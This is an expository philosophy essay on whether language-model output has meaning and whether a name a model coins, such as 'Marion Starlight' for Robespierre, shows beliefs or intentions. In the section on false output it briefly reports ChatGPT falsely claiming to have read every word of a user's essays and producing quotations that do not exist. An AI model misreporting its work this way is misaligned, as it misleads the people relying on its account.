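# Bibliotechnism and the novel reference problem: whether new names coined by language models show beliefs, desires and intentions

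## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bibliotechnism is the view that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are tools for storing and passing on what people have already written, like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, coined the name from the Greek words for "book" and "skill" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They defended the view against the objection that language models write sentences nobody has written before, and then raised a harder objection, which they call the novel reference problem.

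The problem starts from a task that Lederman and Mahowald gave OpenAI's GPT-4, which was to pick a real historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was active in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Readers who know the period will take this to be Robespierre. Yet if the model did what the prompt asked, no text it learned from uses "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre.

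A photocopier can reproduce a name that Robespierre already has, but it cannot give him a new one. People ordinarily give something a new name by intending to use the name for that thing. So if "Marion Starlight" really does stand for Robespierre in GPT-4's text, whose intention attached the name to him? If it was the model's, then language models have at least some of the mental states that bibliotechnists deny them.

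### How a language model generates text

A language model is, at bottom, a device for assigning probabilities to pieces of text. Developers begin by splitting a very large body of human writing into tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or a part of a word. They then train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which actually came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

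−log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and xₜ₊₁ is the one that follows. The quantity is zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

After training, a language model's weights hold an estimate of how human text tends to continue, not the text itself. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) makes this point in his working notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. He puts the number of weights at roughly a billion to a hundred billion, far too few to store everything the model learned from, although models do memorise some passages word for word.

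A language model generates text by repeating a short cycle. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) illustrate it with the words "So long and thanks for all". The model computes a probability for every word, or token, in its vocabulary; the program chooses one, in this case "the"; and the cycle starts again with the longer text. The choice is usually a random draw. If the model gives a token a score z, the program draws that token with a probability proportional to exp(βz), where β is set by the operator. With a large β, the top-scoring token is chosen nearly every time, and with β close to zero, the context has almost no effect on the draw. Because the draw is random, the same request for an invented name can yield different names on different occasions.

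The prompt a user types is the first stretch of this sequence. Most prompts match nothing in the training text exactly, so the model treats differently worded contexts as more or less similar and predicts similar continuations for similar contexts. A component called "attention" does part of this. It represents each token as a list of numbers and forms weighted averages of those lists, with more weight on tokens that are more alike. Shalizi points out that statisticians had known the same operation for decades as kernel smoothing.

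This mechanism allows new names. A program can assemble "Marion Starlight" from tokens that occur throughout its training text in other combinations and with other uses. Once the name has appeared, it becomes part of the input for the following steps, so later occurrences depend in part on the first. The weights don't change during the conversation, so whatever ties the name to Robespierre there must lie in the text so far, together with what the weights already encode about him.

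Developers usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of what they prefer. Human judgement therefore shapes the model twice, first through the training text and then through these ratings. Some philosophers have tried to use the ratings to explain how a model's words get their meaning.

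### Words, inscriptions and reference

If someone writes "Shakespeare" five times on a blackboard, the board contains one word and five inscriptions of it. Philosophers call the word a type and each occurrence a token. Engineers use "token" for the chunks that a model processes, and Shalizi complains that this makes the philosophers' distinction hard to respect, so "inscription" is the safer term for a particular written occurrence. The distinction matters because two inscriptions of the same word can stand for different things, as when "Paris" stands for a city in one sentence and a Trojan prince in another. The string "Marion Starlight" may therefore have existed before, but the problem requires that no inscription of it in the training text refers to Robespierre.

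Reference is the relation between a name and the thing it stands for. Meaning is broader, since a word like "because" has a meaning but doesn't name anything. Lederman and Mahowald assume for simplicity that only proper names refer and that every expression that refers also has a meaning. They add that readers can treat reference and meaning as the same without losing anything essential.

People and inscriptions refer in different ways. Christopher Marlowe might have referred to Queen Elizabeth in conversation or by pointing at her, and in either case he would have had her in mind. The name "Shakespeare" on page 13 of a biography refers to the poet, although the page has nobody in mind. The name on an accidental photocopy of that page refers to him too. Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of inscriptions derivative because it depends on what an author did earlier.

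Whether GPT-4's inscriptions of "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre is therefore a different question from whether GPT-4 itself referred to him. Saying that GPT-4 referred to him already treats the model as an agent. The argument begins with the question about inscriptions, which leaves open whether the model is an agent. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether something that is not an agent could produce inscriptions that refer, without assuming that models themselves refer to anything.

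### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent here is anything that has beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call attitudes. A belief is something one takes to be true, a desire is something one wants, and an intention is something one has settled on doing. People constantly use these notions to explain each other's behavior. For example, someone buys a cup of coffee because she wants coffee and believes that buying it is the best way to get some. The explanation also supports predictions, such as that she probably won't want another cup after having several, but probably will tomorrow.

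Intentions matter more for names than beliefs or desires do. Parents may like the name "Ada" for years and believe that it suits a girl, but it becomes their daughter's name only when they decide to use it for her. On the usual view, wanting and believing seem not to be enough.

Many philosophical theories hold that rabbits, spiders and fish have attitudes in this sense, so on these theories a system can have attitudes without being highly intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that language models are conscious, sentient or intelligent, and they say they doubt views that ascribe consciousness or sentience to them. Philosophers also disagree about what attitudes are. According to one theory, interpretationism, a system has attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. Much of the argument about language models depends on whether that theory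 is right.

The main attraction of ascribing attitudes to language models is that it could help explain their behaviour. If models have beliefs and desires, we can explain what they do in the same way that we explain what people do. Those who deny that models have attitudes need another explanation that is about as good. The most developed proposal of this kind in the dispute is that language models are cultural technologies.

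### Language models as cultural technologies

The proposal comes from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley. In a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), she rejected the debate over whether language models are clever or stupid: "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them." She classed them with writing, print, libraries, search engines and language itself, as techniques for passing information from one group of people to another. On this view, asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent is like asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik developed the idea in a 2023 paper that contrasts transmission with truth and imitation with innovation, and compares the models with children.

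Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, gives the clearest definition of a cultural technology. All technologies are cultural in the weak sense that people hand them down, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people hand things down, as writing, printing and sound recording did. He had been calling the idea "Gopnikism" since late 2022 or early 2023, and thinks he coined the term, though he allows that he may have picked it up from someone else.

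Two easily confused comparisons have done much to spread the idea. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) began *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* with a floor plan that workers at a German construction company photocopied in 2013. Its three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13 because the machine had saved space by storing a single image for labels that looked alike. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT compresses the text of the Web in a similarly lossy way, keeping the gist and filling the gaps with plausible guesses. Shalizi, in his 2023 notes, likened prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and then sampling from what comes next. Lederman and Mahowald quote Shalizi's sentence as Chiang's, but it does not appear in Chiang's article.

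Both writers saw that models do more than copy. Shalizi wrote "something like" a search because a model generates new text instead of reproducing its data. Chiang appealed to interpolation, which fills in a missing point from the points on either side, and gave the example of a lost sock described in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Interpolation is a reasonable first account of new sentences made from old words, but it is less helpful with a new name. Many texts describe Robespierre and many contain invented names, but it is hard to see how a point between them would be a name *for* Robespierre.

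Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) state the view more fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* that March, and add a second set of comparisons, with markets, bureaucracies and democracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, and it can be a figure none of them had in mind. Similarly, they argue, a large model both summarises and reorganises human writing. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. This version leaves more room for novelty than the comparison with a photocopier does, and a defender of bibliotechnism might do well to start from it. But a price is a summary, and the defender would still have to show that a summary can give Robespierre a name.

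Farrell and colleagues say that models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents, but this does not by itself imply that models lack beliefs, desires and intentions. Their standard for an intelligent agent is high. Humans and other animals, they write, can act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and design new goals. A system could fall well short of that and still have a few beliefs and intentions in the thin sense that may apply to a spider.

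Lederman and Mahowald close this gap by stipulation. They define bibliotechnism as the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they acknowledge that the second claim expands Gopnik's position. At least one leading advocate of that position has since accepted the expansion. "These aren't agents with beliefs, desires and intentions," Shalizi wrote in April 2025, adding that the models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. His reason is that telling a model to be an agent only makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. This seems right about how prompting changes the probabilities, but it may not rule out beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists would ask how well attributing such attitudes to the model explains the resulting behaviour.

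Farrell and Shalizi hold this position just as firmly in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and argue that existing AI, like markets and bureaucracies, has nothing that could reasonably be called intentionality. Philosophers use that word for the property of being about something, but here it seems to include having purposes as well.

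### The shape of the dispute

The dispute over coined names can be stated as four claims that cannot all be true. (1) The inscriptions of "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre. (2) A name comes to stand for a thing only if someone introduces it with the intention of using it for that thing. (3) No human being had a suitable intention about this name. (4) The model had none either, because it has no attitudes at all. Bibliotechnists must keep the fourth claim, so they have to give up one of the others. They can deny that the new name refers, explain how a name might come to refer without such an intention, or attribute the intention to a developer, a rater, the user who wrote the prompt, or a reader of the output. Lederman and Mahowald think each option has problems that attributing attitudes to the model avoids. They conclude that the cases are some evidence, though not proof, that language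 models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

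## How a machine's new sentences could inherit their meaning

Language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, and readers understand them easily. Bibliotechnists therefore have to explain how a sentence without an author can mean anything, even when it contains no new names. In the first half of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argue on the bibliotechnists' behalf that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from older text even if it copies no older sentence.

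### Basic and derivative meaning

An inscription has basic meaning if an agent produced it directly. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her inscription has basic meaning and refers to the poet. An inscription has derivative meaning if it gets its meaning from an inscription with basic meaning through a suitable causal chain. The name in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning because the printing process connects it to what she wrote.

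Nobody has to supervise the chain. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page from a book accidentally flying into a malfunctioning photocopier, and they hold that whole sentences on the copies, not only the names, keep their original meaning. If language models resemble this photocopier in the right respects, their output could be meaningful even if nobody intended it to be.

Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only agents can produce basic meaning, so bibliotechnism implies that any meaning in a language model's output is derivative. They admit that the distinction is otherwise rough, and they use only clear examples of each kind.

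Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the view in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but they agree that photocopies usually have a meaning. On their view, a photocopy has a meaning only if the original has one and the copying preserves it. A photograph of an ant trail that happens to be shaped like a sentence means no more than the trail does. A careless hand copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* could contain so many errors that it no longer carried her meaning. A new sentence written by a language model has no original whose meaning it could preserve, so Lederman and Mahowald need something else to pass from the training text to the output.

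### How much generated text is new

Researchers usually measure novelty with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "Shakespeare was born in 1564" contains four bigrams (2-grams), such as "Shakespeare was", and three trigrams (3-grams), such as "Shakespeare was born". An n-gram in generated text is novel if it occurs nowhere in the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald rely on an early study, McCoy and colleagues' *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021; journal version 2023), which compared generated text with human text that the models had not seen. For models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2 to 3 per cent of the generated bigrams (two-word sequences) were novel, against 6 per cent in the human text. For trigrams (three-word sequences), it was 17 to 22 per cent against 31 per cent. Most five-word sequences from every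 model were new. Among sequences longer than six words, nearly all were new, a higher share than in the human text. The models of that time mostly combined familiar word pairs into new sentences.

A larger model showed nearly the opposite pattern. Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, examined Pythia-12B, whose training corpus, the Pile, is open to inspection. The model's output looked novel at every length when compared with documents that the Pile's makers had held back for testing, but a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. Merrill and colleagues therefore used human documents from after the Pile's cutoff date. Compared with those, the generated text was slightly more novel for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. Larger models also produced less novel text than smaller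 ones. Some of the long repeated runs are boilerplate, such as a 64-token run of code that imports Linux libraries and occurs about 213,000 times in the Pile.

Text can be less novel than fresh human writing and still consist largely of new sentences, so these results do not show that language models work like photocopiers. They do suggest that some models copy more than others, and Merrill and colleagues offer the scale of models and data as one explanation for why their findings differ from earlier ones. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) restricts its main study to models with a known training corpus, such as the OLMo family, because copying can be measured accurately only in those models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so outsiders cannot measure how much that model copies.

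*Death of the Novel(ty)* also measures novelty and sense separately. It estimates how improbable an expression is, given the longest matching stretches in the corpus, and has people judge whether the expression makes sense. Bibliotechnists need the same distinction, because a random string of words can be new without meaning anything.

### From single words to whole passages

To find out where inherited meaning begins and ends, Lederman and Mahowald turn to n-gram models, which generate text in a much simpler way than language models do. An n-gram model looks at the last n − 1 words and chooses the next one according to how often each word followed them in the training text:

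P(w | c) = C(c, w) / C(c).

Here c is the sequence of n − 1 preceding words, C(c) is the number of times that sequence is followed by any word in the training text, and C(c, w) is the number of times it is followed by the word w.

Suppose n is 1,000. A run of 999 words hardly ever occurs twice, so only one word can come next at each step. If the model has started on a passage from the biography, it will reproduce the passage, including the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The model is in effect a photocopier, so the sentence has derivative meaning.

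A unigram model, with n equal to 1, ignores context. We can picture it as a program that picks an inscription at random from the whole training text, copies it, and picks again. If it copies an inscription of "Shakespeare", the copy refers to the poet, for the same reason that a photocopy of the name does. But the output as a whole is nearly always gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that "was" makes up one word in a hundred of the training text, "in" one in fifty, "born" one in ten thousand, "Shakespeare" one in a hundred thousand and "1564" one in a million. Five picks in a row would then produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" about once in five billion billion attempts.

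If it happened anyway, Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, because the words would have come together by a fluke, like writing made by wind in sand. No sentence in the training text would have influenced their order. In their metaphor, the model fails to pass on the "glue" that binds words into a sentence.

Bigram and trigram models are harder to classify. After producing "Shakespeare was born in", a bigram model chooses the next word based only on "in". It may choose "1564", but it would be just as likely to if the sentence had begun with "Napoleon". A trigram model uses "born in", which makes a year or a place more likely, though still not Shakespeare's. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that short phrases from such models may have a meaning but that longer sentences probably do not. In a February 2024 draft, they called these models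 "much more of a borderline case" than the unigram model. A 5-gram model chooses "1564" based on all four earlier words, but it can produce the sentence only if somebody has already written those five words in a row.

An n-gram model is therefore reliable over a whole sentence only when it copies from its training text. A language model can use "Shakespeare" directly to predict "1564" even in a sentence that its training text does not contain.

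### What binds the words of a new sentence

Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence inherits its meaning through two causal pathways. One connects each word to earlier inscriptions of that word. The other connects the sentence as a whole to some general feature of the sentences in the training text, and this second pathway combines the meanings of the words into the meaning of the sentence.

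They illustrate the proposal with a very simple program that uses a database to find any names in a sentence, then replaces each with a name drawn at random from all the names in its source text. If someone enters "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the program might return "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written or thought this, and it is false, but it seems perfectly meaningful. "Plato" comes from the source text and the rest of the sentence from the user's input, whose grammatical structure the program reliably keeps.

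This example casts some doubt on the verdict about bigram models. Lederman and Mahowald fault those models because "Shakespeare" influences the end of the sentence only through the words in between, but in the name-swapping program "Plato" has no influence on "1564" at all. The Plato sentence must get its meaning from the fact that the program puts a name exactly where a name stood in a meaningful sentence. The glue can therefore come from a pattern that the program carries over whole, even without a link between each word and every other.

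Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity, and they give a rough test for it. A program passes the test for a property P if it reliably produces output with P when the source text has P, and output without P when the source text lacks it. The name-swapping program passes when P is grammatical structure. A program that printed "Plato was born in 1564" whatever its input would fail, because its output would stay grammatical even if its input were not. Lederman and Mahowald say that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity.

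The property that matters for language models must be more than grammaticality, because a sentence can be grammatical and still mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald borrow an example from a 2018 paper by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues: "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Replacing words with others of the same grammatical category can produce such sentences. Given "Shakespeare was born in Stratford", even the name-swapping program might return "Stratford was born in Plato", which is grammatical but very hard to make sense of.

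Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if and only if someone could understand an inscription of it by the conventions of English. No particular reader has to understand it, and its grammar need not be perfect, since people easily understand sentences with small mistakes. An intelligible sentence can still lack meaning. The sentence that a unigram model produces by a fluke is intelligible, because people can understand other inscriptions of the same words, but on this account it means nothing.

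Language models seem to pass the test for intelligibility. Almost all the text they produce is intelligible, and they would presumably produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. If they do pass, a new sentence from a language model can have derivative meaning. Its words inherit their meanings from earlier inscriptions, and the sentence is intelligible because the sentences in the training text were intelligible.

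The account does not require a model's output to be true. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false, but anyone who knows English can understand it. A wrong date is not evidence against causal sensitivity to intelligibility, but it would be some evidence against it if a model answered every question about Shakespeare's birth with gibberish.

People who complain about false output seem to take its meaning for granted. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays. It produced the claim that it was reading "every word", along with quotations that appear nowhere in her work. Calling the claim false and the quotations fabricated requires treating the output as statements about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that readers merely pretend that a competent speaker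 wrote the text and judge it under that pretence, supplying a meaning that they call "ersatz". The complaints therefore support the view that generated text has meaning, but don't settle whether it does.

### Whether a network copies words

Lederman and Mahowald put "copied" in quotation marks when they apply it to language models. They are right to, because a unigram model can select one inscription and reproduce it, but a language model has no store of inscriptions to select from. During training, every inscription of "Shakespeare" changed the weights a little, and so did inscriptions of "Marlowe" and "sonnet". When the model later produces "Shakespeare", no single earlier inscription is the original.

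This changes the shape of the causal chain but need not break it. An average depends on all the numbers that went into it, although it may equal none of them. Similarly, an inscription of "Shakespeare" in a model's output can depend on thousands of earlier inscriptions at once. Philosophers dispute whether such a chain is enough for the name to refer.

Stone and Stojnić's stronger reply is that people do not store and copy inscriptions either. According to the psychological models of speech they describe, a speaker who wants to mention a dog activates an item in her mental lexicon that connects the concept of a dog to the grammar and sound of the word "dog". She has this item because she learned the word from other people. Stone and Stojnić argue that language models acquire comparable items. Their example is "racket", which can mean a piece of sports equipment or a loud noise. Training pushes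 the model's internal representations of the word in one direction when the surrounding text contains "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it contains "din" and "banging". When the model later produces "racket" in a sentence about tennis, its output depends on a pattern created by earlier inscriptions of that word. If this is right, Lederman and Mahowald can give up the idea of copying and keep the causal chain.

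Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that models have anything like words. Models process tokens, which are frequent strings of characters that often don't match words or other units of meaning. They also point out that "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment. That is true of the list the model first looks up, but the attention mechanism then adjusts the numbers to the surrounding text, so the later representations of the two uses can differ, as Stone and Stojnić explain.

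Lederman and Mahowald address the mismatch between tokens and words by considering n-gram models that work with letters. A unigram model would only print letters in proportion to their frequency. A 10-gram model might reliably print real words, which they would count as evidence that it is causally sensitive to the fact that letters in the training text form words. A photocopier responds to ink and not to words, yet its copies have meaning because it reliably turns pages of words into pages of words. It would be odd to hold language models to a stricter standard by objecting to the small units they work with.

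### Whether intelligibility explains anything

The account explains why people can find meaning in a model's output by appeal to intelligibility, which is the possibility of understanding it. This may look circular, but most of the explanation comes from causal sensitivity, which distinguishes cases that look the same on the page. A unigram model and a language model could both produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and the string would be equally intelligible in both cases. On this account, only the language model's sentence has a meaning, because only its word order depends on the intelligibility of the training text.

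Hattiangadi and Schoubye present Lederman and Mahowald with a dilemma about whether understanding a sentence requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's. If it doesn't, they argue, every string is intelligible, since any string can be understood by the conventions of some possible language. Intelligibility then shows only that readers can supply an ersatz meaning. If a match is required, nobody can understand a model's output, because the model has no interpretation for the reader's to match.

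Neither option seems to fit the published definition. Lederman and Mahowald are concerned with the conventions of English, not of every possible language. They also count a string as intelligible if someone could understand at least one inscription of it, which may be one that a person wrote. A human author and her reader can agree on what "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means, so the string is intelligible wherever it appears. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still insist that intelligibility is not enough for meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald agree, which is why they also require causal sensitivity.

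A more interesting objection uses an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar of English but a very different interpretation. Suppose English* speakers had written the training text, and it had exactly the same statistical properties as ours. Developers would plausibly end up with a model with the same weights and output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

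But this case changes what the training text means while keeping it intelligible. Speakers of English* understand their texts as well as we understand ours, and they would understand the model's output too. A photocopier given visually identical pages from the two communities would likewise produce visually identical copies with different meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have a meaning. The example does seem to show that a model's weights do not by themselves determine what its output means. Bibliotechnists can accept this, since they trace the meaning back to the people who wrote the training text.

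Ambiguity is a greater problem for the account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". Either Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy or the boy was holding it. If a person wrote the sentence, her intention determines which reading is correct, and a photocopy inherits that reading. If a language model produces it as a new sentence, causal sensitivity to intelligibility ensures that the sentence has at least one sensible reading but does not determine which of the two is correct.

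Sometimes the surrounding text will settle which reading is right. If the previous sentence describes Frank swinging a briefcase, a bibliotechnist could say that the model is also sensitive to how sentences in its training text fit together. Lederman and Mahowald allow for changes of this kind. They mention discourse coherence and semantic well-formedness as possible alternatives to intelligibility, and although they think neither is quite adequate, they say that nothing essential depends on the choice. Where the surrounding text leaves both readings open, the sentence may have no settled meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call it meaningless, but this seems too strong because, unlike gibberish, the sentence has exactly two definite readings.

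### Meaning that is neither basic nor inherited

Some meaning may be neither basic nor derivative. Stone and Stojnić describe a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her sentence is meaningful but false, even though she did not intend to use the word "rats" or to say anything about rats. They infer that once a speaker has selected the words, the conventions of English give the sentence its meaning, whatever she intended.

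On Lederman and Mahowald's definitions, her sentence has basic meaning because an agent produced it. But her intentions do not explain why it is about rats. If conventions can explain what a person's slip of the tongue is about, perhaps they can also explain what a language model's sentence is about. Stone and Stojnić compare language models with chess programs. A chess program does not intend to follow the rules, but it can play a creative move that is still a real chess move because its designers made it conform to them.

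The two accounts differ less than they seem to about ordinary sentences, because Stone and Stojnić also require a causal history that links a model's words to earlier uses, and they say that their picture of the lexicon builds in causal sensitivity to intelligibility. The choice between the accounts could matter for new names. If Stone and Stojnić are right, an inscription might have a meaning that no agent gave it and that it did not inherit from an earlier inscription of the same name. Lederman and Mahowald rule this out by stipulation. But English has no convention for a name on its first appearance, as it does for "born", so anyone who follows Stone and Stojnić here has to explain how the name acquires its meaning.

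### Whether the prompt counts as source text

A language model receives text from its users as well as from its developers. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her tortoise is called Bramblewick and asks for a poem about him. "Bramblewick" in the poem will surely refer to the tortoise, even if no training text uses the name for him. In their February 2024 draft, Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt as part of the source text, which gives the right result. The name in the poem inherits its reference from the name in the prompt, and the owner's use of the name has basic meaning.

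The published paper describes the source text as the material that models learn from and mentions prompts separately. The argument seems to need the wider definition, which includes prompts. Even the name-swapping program depends on it, because the frame "was born in 1564" comes from the sentence that someone enters, not from the program's stock of names.

The wider definition also has to cover a model's own earlier output, which can pass on its meaning just as a photocopy can itself be photocopied. The same holds for machine-written text in a training corpus, which the 2024 draft sets aside. In each case the chain must eventually reach an inscription with basic meaning. "Marion Starlight" doesn't fit this pattern because the prompt did not supply the name. Later inscriptions can inherit their reference from the first, but the first has no earlier inscription of the name to inherit from.

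## Whether familiar names in generated text keep their reference

Names already in the training text, such as "Peano" or "Shakespeare", should be the easy case for bibliotechnists. Lederman and Mahowald describe two causal pathways, one of which links each word in a model's output to earlier inscriptions of that word. On this account, "Shakespeare" in generated text refers to the poet because it did in older text. This explanation relies on a theory of how names pass from one user to the next, which philosophers devised for people, who have intentions. They disagree about whether it also covers programs that have none.

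### How names pass from speaker to speaker

According to an older theory, usually attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever best fits the description that competent users associate with it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke objected that the description people have in mind is often false. The lecture notes *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) explain his best-known example. Many people think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, and this may be what they chiefly associate with his name. If the description theory were right, "Einstein" would refer to Oppenheimer when they use it, and their sentence "Einstein invented the bomb" would be true, when in fact it is a false claim about Einstein.

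Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives a starker case. Martha has lived for years with an isolated people in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she repeats the claim or asks whether Obama is still alive, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

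Kripke's alternative is the causal-historical theory. Parents name a baby and talk about him, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who once heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can refer to him, even if they have forgotten who mentioned him and could not tell him from Gell-Mann, another physicist.

Kripke added the condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears the emperor's name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition, so his "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark. Martha can meet it easily, because she only has to intend to refer to whoever her informant meant. But language models can't meet it if, as bibliotechnists hold, they have no intentions.

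### The argument from a word's history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2024), Mandelkern and Linzen apply the causal-historical theory to language models. They argue that the strings a model learns from have histories that connect them to the world. They are replying to the argument that a model's words cannot refer because the model learns only from strings of symbols, and nothing in those strings connects them to the world.

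Suppose some ants carve a path that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts a friend the same sentence, which he found in an article that contained nothing else. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano and believes nothing true about him, but his use of the name leads back to Peano through other people's uses, and the ants' path does not. The inscriptions of "Peano" in a model's training text also lead back to him, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's output may resemble Luke's message more than the ants' path.

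The argument has three premises. (1) A name refers because of its history of use in a community, whatever the individual speaker believes or has experienced. (2) The names in the training text have such a history. (3) A model trained on the text belongs to the community, or at least takes part in its use of the names. Mandelkern and Linzen treat the third premise as central and cautiously accept it. They leave open whether models can have the intention Kripke required.

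The second premise is hard to deny, but Luke's case does not establish the first. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts a speaker may not know, but they point out that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Luke doesn't know who Peano was, but he presumably intends to use the name for whoever the article was about. His case therefore leaves open whether people can refer without intentions, even though it shows that they can do so without such knowledge.

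### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes the same point from Kripke's text. Kripke occasionally spoke of a causal connection between a name and its bearer, but when he described how people pass names on, he appealed to their intentions. On Kripke's theory, a speaker's use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person she learned it from used it for Nixon and because she intends to use it for the same man. Without the second condition, the theory becomes what Ostertag calls naive externalism, on which a word's history alone grounds its reference. Ostertag notes that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism depends on it.

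He also argues that naive externalism fails by its own standard, because history doesn't explain enough. To explain why one thing is the case rather than another, we have to cite something that makes the difference. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. If José and Maryan never had untreated syphilis, John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, but it wouldn't explain why he has it and another untreated patient doesn't.

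Ostertag applies this to an example that Mandelkern and Linzen take from Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. On Earth, "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, and the word's history can explain this because only H₂O figures in it. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because everyone who has used the word in the presence of H₂O has also used it in the presence of oxygen.

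Even if ordinary speakers defer to chemists, chemists do not apply "water" only to pure H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water, and what they count as water varies even in the laboratory, since a warm water bath and a study sensitive to isotopes call for different substances. Somebody would have to pick out the relevant uses, which seems to require the beliefs and discriminating abilities that naive externalists wanted to do without.

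The first premise therefore looks false as a general account of what grounds reference. This weakens the case for language models less than it might seem to, because the oxygen problem concerns how "water" came to refer to H₂O, and a model only has to take over the reference that people have already fixed, however they did so. A defender can still make the narrower claim that a word's history preserves its reference once people have fixed it.

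The harder problem for the defender is Kripke's condition, which concerns how a name's reference is carried forward from earlier uses. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents generated text from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if speakers can refer without deferring to earlier usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024) begin *On the referential capacity of language models* with a reason for wanting generated names to refer. If a model wrote a partly wrong biography of Peano, and "Peano" in it referred to nobody, we could not call the wrong parts false.

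Baggio and Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, but only for a narrow class of expressions, chiefly proper names and words for natural kinds such as "water". "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but these do not lead back to an object or a substance. "Here" and "now" require a speaker at a particular place and time, and readers can often understand "us" and "them" only by guessing whom the speaker has in mind. They extend the criticism to other externalist accounts, including Lederman and Mahowald's.

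Baggio and Murphy's objection has limited force against Lederman and Mahowald, who already assume that only proper names refer and explain the meaning of whole sentences through causal sensitivity to intelligibility. Their second challenge concerns only names, which Baggio and Murphy accept can refer.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words do not refer to things in the world. On their internalist view, a word is something like an instruction to the mind's systems, and people refer by using words in suitable grammatical combinations. "Lion" on its own refers to nothing, though someone can refer to a lion with "that lion". The ants' path and Luke's message give readers exactly the same visual data, and the difference is that readers suspect Luke was trying to say something. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither language models nor their words can refer, which is hard to reconcile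 with their earlier concession about names.

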